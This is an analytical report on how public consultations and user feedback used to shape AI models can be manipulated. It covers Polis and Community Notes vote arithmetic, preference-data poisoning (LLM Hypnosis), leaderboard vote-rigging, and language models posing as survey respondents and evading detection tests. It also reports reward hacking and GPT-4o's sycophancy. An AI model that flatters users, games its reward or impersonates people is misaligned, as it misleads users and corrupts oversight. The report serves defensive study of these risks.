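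A rule that requires agreement across sides lets either side block a result by withholding its agreement. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, which describes the version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, a note appears only if enough people who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. Bridging systems are meant to work this way, and the rule protects each side from notes that only its opponents trust. But a group can also use it to block a note without any allies on the other side, while a group that wants a note displayed has to win support from both sides or fake that support.

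The veto is strongest where one side has few raters. Suppose 51 raters at 0.5 and 17 at −0.5 all rate a note Helpful, which gives it a score of 0.55. Pushing the note below the threshold would then take 28 new accounts at 0.5 rating it Not Helpful, but only 13 at −0.5. The algorithm has less evidence about what people at −0.5 think, so each rating from there counts for more.

Forging and blocking agreement differ more in the preparation they require than in the number of accounts. A forger has to build convincing rating histories on a side they may not belong to. Real partisans who want to block a note already have the right histories, so they can rate as they always do and make sure that enough of them turn up. Blocking does not always take fewer accounts than forging, since the one-sided note in the earlier example needed only a few false ratings to pass.

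Blocking a note is also harder to notice than forging one. X shows a forged note to everyone who sees the post, which brings in more ratings that may remove it. A note that attackers block early is never shown to the public, so it attracts fewer new raters who might reverse the outcome. It also looks like an ordinary failure, since 88.1% of all notes in X's data are in the category "Needs More Ratings". Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in the number of displayed notes from one side. This could expose a broad campaign, but it would probably miss an attack on a few important notes.

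A successful veto leaves the post without a note, which benefits the post's author. In a consultation on AI values, who benefits would depend on what the developer does when no value wins support from every side. If the model then keeps its existing behaviour, anyone who likes that behaviour can get their way by blocking agreement, without persuading people or faking support.

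## How exposed are Polis consultations and the AI constitutions drawn from them?

Unlike Community Notes, Polis sorts participants into opinion groups before it looks for agreement between them. A small block of coordinated accounts can do a great deal of damage if the algorithm treats it as its own group, but does little inside a large one.

### From votes to opinion groups

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, set out the method that the platform's developers designed. A consultation runs as follows:

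1. The convener, meaning the organisation that runs the consultation, writes a question and some seed statements to start people off.
2. Participants see one short statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements for others to vote on.
3. The software picks each person's next statement semi-randomly, favouring some statements over others.
4. It records the votes in a table, with +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass, and fills each gap with the statement's average vote.
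5. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most, reduces the table to a two-dimensional map. People who vote alike appear close together.
6. A clustering algorithm called k-means divides the people on the map into two to five opinion groups.
7. The software scores each statement by its support across the groups.

The grouping generally leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times.

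The final score is the group-informed consensus, the product of the groups' estimated agreement rates. Polis estimates each group's rate as

(agreeing votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

*Group Informed Consensus*, from The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, explains that the added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in a group has voted. The vote total includes passes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

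### One block of accounts, two results

Suppose two groups of 100 people each vote on a statement, and 80 in the first group and 70 in the second agree. Someone then adds 20 accounts that all disagree.

| Position of the 20 accounts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet added | 81/102 × 71/102 | 0.553 |
| Inside the second group | 81/102 × 71/122 | 0.462 |
| In a group of their own | 81/102 × 71/102 × 1/22 | 0.025 |

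Twenty accounts in a group of their own lower the score as far as 2,142 accounts would inside the second group. A separate block could also promote a weak statement by agreeing with it and rejecting its rivals. A statement that only half of each original group supports would score 0.239, more than nine times the score of the statement in the table.

The accounts' position on the map depends on all their votes. If they vote like the second group on everything except the target statement, they will be placed near that group and probably join it. To form a separate group, they have to vote like one another and unlike everyone else on many statements. The map has only two dimensions, so this difference also has to be among the largest in the conversation. That may not take many accounts, because the second dimension can capture little of the variation in votes. In a Taiwanese consultation on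 Uber, Small and colleagues found that it captured only 6.2%, compared with 22% for the first.

Polis chooses the number of groups by running k-means for every number from two to five and comparing the silhouette coefficients. This coefficient measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other group. For one person it is

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

where a is the average distance to members of the person's own group and b is the average distance to members of the nearest other group. The number of groups with the best overall result wins.

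Suppose that people in the same original group are on average 1 unit apart on the map, and people in different groups are 4 units apart. The 20 accounts are 0.2 units from one another and 4 units from the first group. If they are 1.5 units from the second group, the average coefficient is 0.73 with two groups and 0.57 with three, so Polis absorbs them. If they are 3 units away, two groups give 0.68 and three give 0.73, so the accounts get their own group. (The real procedure first gathers participants into up to 100 small clusters, which this example ignores.)

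Polis changes the number of groups only after a new number comes out best four times in a row. Each calculation starts from the result of the previous one, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the outcome. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations and recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone in 112 of them. The recalculated number differed from the reported one in 42 conversations, and was higher in 33 of those. The same final votes can therefore produce different groups, and so different consensus scores. Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the exported data, which makes it hard for an outsider to check whether a block of accounts changed them.

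An attacker's accounts are visible in the results if they form their own group, although a sincere minority would look much the same. They are harder to notice if they blend into a large group, but the attacker then needs far more of them.

### Routing, flooding and moderation

The score also depends on which statements people see. Polis gives each statement a weight, and the chance that a participant sees it next is proportional to that weight:

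[ A × (1 − P) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5)) ]²

A and P are the estimated shares of voters who agree and who pass, and N is the number of votes so far. E is larger for statements that help separate people on the map. The last term gives new statements a boost that starts at 9 and falls to 3 after ten votes.

Early votes can greatly change this weight. If E stays constant, five agreements make a new statement 2.7 times as likely to appear, while five passes cut its weight by a factor of nearly 500. A few early participants could therefore hide a statement from most later ones, and their passes would keep its score low. Early disagreements reduce the weight less than early passes do, but Gelauff calculates that a statement with ten disagreements still has only 1/121 of the weight of one with ten agreements. Polis chose statements with equal probability instead of using these weights until January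 2018 and again, because of a bug, between March 2025 and July 2026.

An attacker could also flood a conversation with new statements, which the boost would push ahead of older ones. Each statement would then probably get fewer votes, because in Gelauff's data, 10% more statements went with only about 2% more votes per participant. If that relationship held, doubling the number of statements would reduce the votes on each by about 43%. The Computational Democracy Project's *Scale* acknowledges that votes would be sparse in a conversation with 10,000 statements.

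Each account has more influence when few people have voted on a statement. If three members of a group have voted and all agree, the group's estimated agreement is 0.80, and a fourth member who disagrees lowers it to 0.67. If 100 members have voted and all agree, one more who disagrees lowers it only from 0.99 to 0.98.

Moderators can stop a flood by rejecting statements. In the 112 conversations Gelauff could classify by number of statements offered, conveners rejected 45% of participants' submissions. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* recommends removing spam, duplicates and statements with more than one idea. When two statements make the same point, the one already accepted stays, so an early group can set the wording, as with values cards. The University of Melbourne's *Polis conversation moderation* adds a rule against factual claims that can't easily be verified, so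 the moderator decides which claims those are. Polis does not tell participants whether a moderator rejected their statement.

Gelauff's data are mildly reassuring about how conveners use this power. Among statements that at least ten other people had voted on, those that conveners then rejected had drawn 9.3 percentage points less agreement than comparable statements in the same conversation. Most of the gap came from people passing, and disagreement was not significantly higher. This suggests that moderators were mainly removing unclear or irrelevant statements rather than unpopular opinions. The data can't show what they removed before anyone had voted.

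Conveners also write the seed statements, with a median of 23 per conversation, and 61% of conveners added more after voting began. Small and colleagues point out that early statements tend to collect more votes and that the platform relies on "benevolent moderators".

### A thin record of manipulation

Documented cases of manipulation on Polis are scarce. Gelauff collected 271 conversations and excluded two over concerns about the integrity of the votes, without saying what had happened in them. The software normally recognises participants by a browser cookie, so someone who clears it can return as a new person. In its critique *What we think about Polis*, the rival platform @agoracitizen.network argues that one person could pose as many by using several devices or virtual private networks, but it gives no example of anyone doing so.

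The Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis* accepts that there are several ways to game the system and says many would be trivial to detect in the data. It declines to describe them, to avoid speeding up an arms race "if and when it begins". It also argues that a large turnout from one camp is valuable and doesn't count as gaming, because the convener may know less about that camp than they think. This argument is reasonable when the aim is to map opinion, but less reassuring when a developer turns the highest-scoring statements into rules for a model, because the turnout can change both the groups and the scores.

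Small and colleagues say that Polis discourages trolling, partly by not letting participants reply to one another. They don't measure the effect, and a ban on replies would not stop anyone from voting through several accounts. Their main case, the Uber consultation, had close to 2,000 participants, including taxi drivers and Uber drivers with money at stake. Small and colleagues don't describe any search for coordinated accounts among the participants.

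There also seems to be no published simulation of an attack on Polis like the one Selvam and colleagues ran on Community Notes, and no reported campaign like the one Indicator found on X. The percentages from the Community Notes simulation do not carry over to Polis, which uses a different algorithm. The lack of such reports is only weak evidence that Polis is safe. The median conversation in Gelauff's data had 332 participants and lasted 11 days, so few may have been worth attacking. A systematic search is also difficult because there is no public index of conversations.

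Open polls on more prominent subjects have attracted organised voting. After a US presidential debate in 2019, users of the forum 4chan and a pro-Trump Reddit group urged others to inflate one candidate's results in online polls, according to Mother Jones' *Trolls Tried to Boost Yang and Williamson in Online Polls* (2019). Professional polls are harder to manipulate because the pollster generally decides whom to contact.

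### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used a recruited panel of this kind to write a constitution for a language model (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). A survey company supplied 1,002 US adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted more spam.

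They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But passing the filter required more than having heard of ChatGPT, so it probably excluded more than 42% of Americans. The panel therefore represented Americans who were already interested in AI.

Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements, or all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, and moderation reduced the total to 275. Polis's standard method found two opinion groups. (The paper gives their sizes as 708 and 386, which adds up to more than 1,002.)

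The researchers ranked the statements by group-informed consensus. They counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution Anthropic was already using, so they went down the public ranking until they had 95 ideas there too, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. They then merged duplicates and reworded the statements as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". This left the 75 principles.

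The cut-off demanded much more than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule. To reach the cut-off score of 0.723, a statement needed about 85% agreement in each of the two groups, or more in one to make up for less in the other. A bare majority in both would have scored little more than 0.25. The same score would have required 90% agreement in each of three groups, or 94% in each of five. The researchers kept the cut-off from becoming stricter with more groups by fixing the number of ideas rather than the score, but a different number of groups could still have changed the ranking.

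Researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The models scored about the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and maths (85.6% and 85.2%). Raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, while the other model scored slightly better for harmlessness, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

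Some differences between the models seemed to follow from particular principles. The public constitution included "Choose the response that is least scary", and the model trained on it declined to tell a scary story about death, while the other model told one. This is suggestive at best, because the researchers picked prompts likely to bring out differences and had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how well a model trained this way follows a specific principle.

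### Who could have changed the public constitution?

Recruitment through a survey company was the main protection against outsiders. An organised group could not send its members to an open website, and anyone with Sybil accounts would have had to get them past the company and the screening questions. The panel offered less protection against members who voted strategically, though they would have found it hard to coordinate because they were recruited separately.

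A small block inside the panel could still have removed a principle, because the votes were sparse. Each of the 275 statements received about 139 votes on average, of which perhaps 49 came from the smaller group. A statement with about 90% agreement in both groups would have scored 0.81. Seven extra disagreements from the smaller group would have taken it below 0.723, and seven people are less than 1% of the panel. But participants voted on only about one statement in eight, so the seven would have had to keep voting until that statement appeared. If members had voted at the average rate, the block would have needed more than 50 of them to produce seven votes on it.

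Adding a harmful principle would have been harder because it needed wide support in both groups, though ambiguous wording could have helped it pass. One principle that passed favours responses that are likely to "go along with the flow of conversation and questions without filter". People could support this as a call for openness without wanting a chatbot to answer dangerous questions. Nothing suggests that its author meant to mislead anyone, but people can agree with a vague statement even if they would disagree about what it permits.

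The researchers had far more influence than any participant. They removed about three quarters of the submitted statements during moderation. Some of these were duplicates or nonsense, but rejecting others required judgment. The researchers rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model could not report anything. That reason would not apply to a model that can send messages.

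They also wrote 21 seed statements and based seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, given the total number of statements. But at least nine of the 75 principles closely follow a seed, which gives some reason to doubt this. Most of the nine are uncontroversial, such as opposing torture and being as helpful as possible, so participants might have proposed them anyway. The contentious seeds did worse. The paper gives two examples of statements that failed because the opinion groups disagreed, and both were seeds. One put the common good first and the other put individual liberty first.

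The researchers limited their own discretion by setting the moderation criteria in advance and having two or three people independently split and merge statements, then settle their differences by consensus. They also published the anonymised data and the code they used to create the constitution, so outsiders can recompute the result.

The trial has had few obvious successors. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) pursues the related idea of combining the public's will with expert knowledge, and at least one open-source project lets communities use Polis votes to write constitutions for their own models. The 2023 trial remains the clearest case of a developer training a language model on principles members of the public had voted for. A developer that repeated it on an open website would lose the protection of the panel, and the votes on each statement would be just as sparse unless far more people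 took part.

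## What does a skewed judgment do once a model is trained on it?

A skewed judgment can affect a trained model more than it affected the vote, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores best. Suppose 100 annotators compare a strict answer with a lenient one and split evenly. The reward model scores the two answers equally, so a language model that gave each one half the time before training still does afterwards. Ten fake annotators then choose the strict answer, making the count 60 to 50. In the training formula given earlier, β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If β is 1, the odds of the strict answer are multiplied by 1.2. If β is 10, they are multiplied by 1.2 to the tenth power, or 6.2, and the trained model would give the strict answer 86% of the time, although only 55% of the labels favoured it.

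Honest labels on the same comparison dilute the fake ones. If 1,000 honest annotators had split evenly, the ten fake labels would have raised the strict answer's share to only 55%, even with β at 10. Honest labels on other subjects may not help at all.

A reward model can't store a score for every possible answer, so it learns which features of an answer predict approval and applies them to prompts that nobody judged. If raters prefer strict answers about homework, the model may learn to favour strictness in advice about bedtimes or managing employees.

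A language model applies the principles in a constitution to many prompts by design, so a skewed principle affects many judgments. If the model applied one randomly chosen principle out of 75 to each of 75,000 comparisons, the skewed principle would decide about 1,000 of them. No honest voter would judge those comparisons, so nothing would dilute the error after the vote.

### One user's upvotes

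In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could change a model by voting on its answers. Their simulated user could write prompts and vote answers up or down, but couldn't write the answers. The user prompted the model so that it sometimes produced a chosen falsehood, then upvoted the falsehood.

Most of the experiments trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on 2,000 examples. Of these, 200 were poisoned, meaning they came from the simulated attacker, and the rest were ordinary feedback from a public dataset. The training method, KTO, makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted answers less likely.

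| What the votes promoted | Model chose it in two-option questions | Model produced it in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up animal | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts (5% before) | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | No lasting effect |
| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who checked only standard benchmarks would have missed the attack.

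The open-ended results for false facts are much less alarming. The model reverted to its earlier knowledge even when 40% of 5,000 examples were poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 were poisoned, it produced the promoted content in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can strengthen a model's existing behavior more easily than they can replace its knowledge. Value judgments may be closer to the code case, because a model can already give both strict and lenient advice, but the experiments did not test values.

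The result also depends on the training method. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, produced a reported effect of 11% on two-option questions and 5% in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO results, but both figures are far below the 51% and 65% in the table. They used small open models, and a commercial developer may filter feedback before training on it.

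### Which honest judgments count?

When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones in the financial news experiment, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. They conclude that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data.

Mathematical work seems to point the other way. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds false comparisons needs a number that grows in proportion to the original dataset. Yang and colleagues themselves study an attacker who can only reverse existing labels. They use a simplified form of DPO, in which a model's preference for an answer depends on a weighted sum of the answer's features. Each label pushes those weights in some direction, and reversing a label changes the total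 push by a fixed amount. To make training settle on a chosen target, the attacker has to reverse at least

‖g‖ / (2τ)

labels, where ‖g‖ is the strength with which the honest data would push the model away from the target, and τ is a setting of the training method. If ‖g‖ is 20 and τ is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 100 reversals. Since ‖g‖ adds up the pushes from all the labels, twice as much similar honest data would roughly double this minimum.

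The two findings are compatible because the attackers have different goals. In the mathematical work, the attacker wants the whole model to match a target and has to outweigh all the honest data. Hillel and colleagues' attacker wants the model to accept one claim, and only labels relevant to that claim work against it. In the simplified DPO model, a comparison between two equally strict answers does not change the weight on strictness, so even a million such comparisons would not protect it. The ordinary feedback in Hillel and colleagues' experiment came from general conversations, and they think most of it was unrelated to the false headlines.

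A public consultation should therefore count the honest judgments on each question. The moral graph trial had 500 participants, but each arrow in the graph received at most about 15 judgments, and an attacker trying to change an arrow has to overcome only those.

The share of false labels also predicts the damage poorly, because an attacker can choose which labels to change. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a way to reduce the number of reversed labels in a poisoned dataset while still producing the same reward function. Random mistakes at the same rate would do less harm because they partly cancel out.

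Experiments on poisoned preference data go back to at least 2023, and researchers are starting to propose defences. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that withstand a limited number of reversed labels, though a developer would still have to guess how many to prepare for. The strategyproof training described earlier instead limits what a labeler can gain by lying.

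### Hearts and thumbs

Training on live feedback can distort a model even when nobody attacks it. Meta tried such training with its Meta AI chatbot, where users can put a heart (a "Love reaction") on a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on one million examples to predict these hearts. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, so the researchers raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%.

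The reward model predicted real behaviour well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. The researchers then trained three versions of a model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but gave the reward for predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
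|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye, and at the highest weight it sometimes did so turn after turn while the user was still talking, which nobody had voted for. This is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its score instead of doing what the score was meant to measure.

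The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Han and colleagues tried filtering out such examples, but this helped only slightly. They kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on the separate safety reward to limit the harm. The safety reward could work against dangerous requests, but it would do little against a campaign for a value that looks harmless.

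Han and colleagues did not test such a campaign, but hearts are rare, which would probably help it. Their dataset contained 100,000 replies with hearts. If 1,000 organised users each gave hearts to ten different replies of one kind, and all 10,000 replies were added to the dataset, they would make up 9% of the replies with hearts.

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

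OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so OpenAI thinks the feedback probably amplified the problem. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment did not separate the effects of these changes.

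Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The user trial measured much the same approval that the new reward encouraged, so it was unlikely to expose the flaw. An organised group could exploit the same overlap by influencing both the reward and the test meant to check it. OpenAI has since promised that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a release even when user tests look good.

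### Bridging as a reward

Hearts and thumbs reward whatever is popular with the people who react. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose rewarding agreement across viewpoints instead. Three of them work on Community Notes at X. Their method, reinforcement learning from community feedback, would train a language model to write notes:

1. A reward model learns from past ratings to predict how different kinds of raters would respond to a new note.
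2. The language model writes a note, and the reward model predicts its ratings from a varied set of raters.
3. The Community Notes formula turns those predictions into a note intercept, the score for support that shared viewpoint does not explain.
4. Training makes notes with high predicted intercepts more likely.

A model could learn to write notes that get higher predicted ratings without being better. In the simplified version of the formula used earlier, with 34 predicted raters on each side, a blunt note with average predicted ratings of 0.9 on the left and 0.5 on the right would have an intercept of 0.31. A softer version with an average predicted rating of 0.85 on both sides would have an intercept of 0.44, above the 0.40 that X requires for display. The softer note gets the higher reward whether it is fairer or just leaves out the fact that the right disliked.

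Li and colleagues call this danger "helpfulness hacking". They warn that a model might write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong, and that notes could converge on a bland, inoffensive style. They suggest also rewarding notes for novelty, which might reduce the blandness but would not make the notes more accurate.

Forged ratings could add a further error. If they led the reward model to overestimate the right's approval of one style by 0.1, every note in that style would score about 0.04 higher. This would rarely matter for a single note, but training would steer the model towards that style on every post.

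Real people rate each Community Note before X displays it, so they can reject a note that scores well only with predicted raters. Their ratings can also improve later predictions. A general chatbot trained on the same reward would lack this safeguard, because its answers would reach users without being rated first.

Parts of the proposal now exist. Researchers have used a scoring model trained on past ratings to choose among many AI-written notes, although this selects notes without training the writer. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes X's own AI note writer, which X has released with its model-training code. X also lets AI writers with a higher success rate submit more notes, which favours writers that please raters even if nobody trains them on the ratings. In February 2026, X introduced a feature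 that has AI draft a note and contributors suggest changes. Keith Coleman, one of Li's co-authors, told Engadget that it offered "continuous learning from community feedback" (*X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, 2026). There still seems to be no published test of a language model trained with the predicted intercept as its reward.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same name for a different method. They trained one model to predict which of two scientific papers had more citations, then used its judgments to train another model to propose research ideas. Their most accurate judging model was right about 83% of the time on papers matched by field and date. The method has no bridging step, so its success is only weak evidence that Li and colleagues' proposal would work.

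### AI note writers on X

AI writers already do well with the human raters on Community Notes. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the US think tank R Street Institute, examined X's data from September 2025 to March 2026. In that time, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. When raters reached a clear verdict, they accepted 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones.

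These figures compare notes on different posts. X offers AI writers posts that users have already flagged, while people can write notes on any post. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran an AI writer on X for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.07% of the AI's 1,614 notes and 18.02% of the 1,332 human notes. This comparison disadvantages the AI, because its notes usually arrived later and received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

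The AI's advantage varied with raters' viewpoints. In Li and Bakker's main statistical model, AI notes gained about 0.10 on the 0-to-1 rating scale from raters at the centre and from those at −0.5, on the left. At 0.5, on the right, the gain was about 0.01, and beyond roughly 0.55 it became a loss. A model trained to raise the average could therefore improve its score mainly by pleasing raters at the centre and on the moderate left.

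Raters also have complaints that a bridging score doesn't capture well. R Street Institute found that raters gave half of the "Not Helpful" ratings on AI notes because they thought no note was needed. Some of the rejected notes were accurate but missed a joke. High ratings don't guarantee accuracy either. A researcher who built an AI writer for election rumours reports in Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that raters may not approve even an accurate, neutrally worded correction.

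A few operators could gain a large influence. AI notes made up 13.9% of displayed notes in R Street Institute's data, and Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to a report that eight bots now write half of all Community Notes. If several of these bots learned the same flaw in the ratings, it would appear in a large share of the notes that raters see. A reward model trained on those notes would then have fewer examples without the flaw to learn from.

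### Votes that rank whole models

Votes can also influence which models people and companies choose, even if nobody trains on the votes. Chatbot Arena, a public website, shows users answers from two unnamed models and ranks models by how often users prefer their answers. The site hides the names to stop people from voting for a favourite.

Yangsibo Huang, Milad Nasr and colleagues showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) that hiding the models' names offers limited protection. They could identify the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. In an offline simulation of the site, an attacker with this ability could change the ranking with about 1,000 votes.

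In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2025), Wenting Zhao, Alexander Rush and Tanya Goyal found that if 10% of votes were poor, a model's rank could change by up to five places. The poor votes could come from attackers or from visitors who didn't bother to judge carefully.

Small numbers of votes matter most when models have similar ratings. On the usual rating scale, a model that has won half of 3,000 contests against equal rivals would gain about 11 points from 100 false wins. If it trailed the next model by five points, those votes would move it ahead.

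Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with the site's developers on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on voting speed and checks for malicious users, and the developers were adding logins and another test to block bots. These measures make false votes more expensive, but they do not stop a real person from recognising a favourite model and voting for it.

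## Can fake participants be kept out?

An organiser can keep out most fake accounts by choosing participants instead of letting people sign up themselves, and can make fake accounts more expensive by checking identities. Even then, the organiser can't tell whether participants are giving their own views, because someone with a valid passport may still be paid to vote a certain way.

### Seven ways to admit people

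| Entry rule | What it shows | Cost to an attacker | Cost to an honest participant | Whom it leaves out | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open link | Someone, or some program, opened the page | Almost nothing | A click | People who never see the link | Low |
| Phone number | Access to a working number | About $3 a month per number | Entering a code | People without a phone of their own | Ties answers to a number |
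| Government identity | A valid document | Forging, borrowing or renting documents | Scanning a document | People without papers, or afraid to show them | Ties a legal name to opinions |
| Recruited panel | An account that passed the panel company's checks | Accepted accounts with good records, which the company must then select | Signing up and building a record | People who don't take surveys | The company holds a long history |
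| Random selection by post | A reply from a chosen household | Winning over households that already have invitations | Answering a letter | People without a fixed address | The organiser knows the address |
| Vouching network | An existing member's support | Corrupting a member, and perhaps losing a deposit | Finding someone to vouch | People who know no members | Reveals social ties, and sometimes a face |
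| Proof-of-personhood credential | One account for each body or mind | Buying or renting people's credentials | An iris scan or a timed test | People who can't reach the scanner or take the test, or who refuse | Nobody can replace a leaked iris |

The $3 comes from the Community Notes cost estimate. At that price, 1,000 phone-checked accounts would cost $3,000 for a month.

An open survey link can attract fake responses even when little is at stake. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that researchers promoted on social media and through professional groups in 2025, expecting about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

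An identity check attaches a name to an account, but the person who passes the check may not be the one who answers. Westwood (2025) makes this point about surveys in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. The survey company Prolific advertises its participants as "100% human, ID-checked". Yet *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Copying or pasting doesn't prove that a participant used a language model, but an identity check could not have ruled that out.

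To select people randomly by post, the organiser draws addresses from a list and invites only those households, so extra accounts are useless without extra invitations. Westwood thinks polls that recruit by address are probably immune to AI respondents. Unequal turnout can still skew their results. In the earlier example of a town of 10,000 adults, 60% of church members and 5% of other residents took part. If the developer wrote to 500 random adults and they replied at those rates, church members would again supply 57% of the answers. Payments and reminders that raised the other residents' response rate to 30% would cut the church members' share to 18%.

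Vouching networks and personhood credentials try to verify that each participant is a different person without relying on a government. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman) describes two of them. In Proof of Humanity, applicants submit a video and a refundable deposit, and an existing member vouches for them. Members then have several days to challenge the application, and a challenger wins the deposit if an online court agrees. A false profile that survived could presumably vouch for another. World ID scans people's irises and stores a code derived from the scan. It had more than three million participants by late 2023, but sellers on Chinese websites were offering credentials from Cambodia and Kenya, at one point for an alleged $30 each.

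### Language models as survey respondents

The value consultations that AI developers have run so far have relied mainly on recruited panels to keep out fake participants. Westwood tested whether a language model could pass as a member of such a panel. He gave OpenAI's o4-mini model an invented age, education, income and political party, and about 500 words of general instructions. The model then answered attention checks, the questions that survey companies use to catch careless people and simple bots. It made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

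Some surveys screen for language models with tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The model declined 97.7% of these tasks. Completing a survey cost about 5 cents, and the typical payment was $1.50.

When Westwood added one sentence telling the model never to answer in a way that was negative towards China, the share of its answers that named China as America's main military rival fell from 86% to 12%. He also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers would have been enough to change the leader in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents.

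These results are better evidence about the model's answers than about its ability to get into a panel. To save time, Westwood generated most of the data without the part of the program that imitates mouse movements and typing. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than staying in a panel undetected, because the company can compare a member's devices and behaviour over many surveys. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply. Their objection is still fair, and Westwood himself notes that an attacker would have to create accounts and get them selected.

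The dispute then moved to how many respondents are already AI. In another 2026 exchange, Westwood and Samuel Frederick audited one platform using typing speed and pasting. Rothschild and colleagues complained that the audit did not include its questions or methods, and that it probably counted people as AI respondents when they had only used a language model for help.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) supplied better evidence in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave the same survey to 211 people in person, to AI agents and to respondents on seven platforms. They kept five of 12 detection tests, the ones that flagged many agents and few people.

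| Who or what answered | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Five other platforms | 8.6% to 19.6% |
| Amazon's Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |
| Commercial agents with simple instructions | 100% |
| ChatGPT Atlas with a person helping | 66.7% |
| Custom agents whose designers had not seen the tests | 100% |
| Custom agent whose designer knew the tests | 0% (four tests) |

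The best test, which measured typing, caught every commercial agent working from simple instructions and flagged none of the people tested in person. Its focus on typing helps explain why agents that write convincing answers can still fail. The designer of the undetected agent did not try to get past the fifth test, reCAPTCHA, because they wanted to avoid breaking web browsers' terms and conditions.

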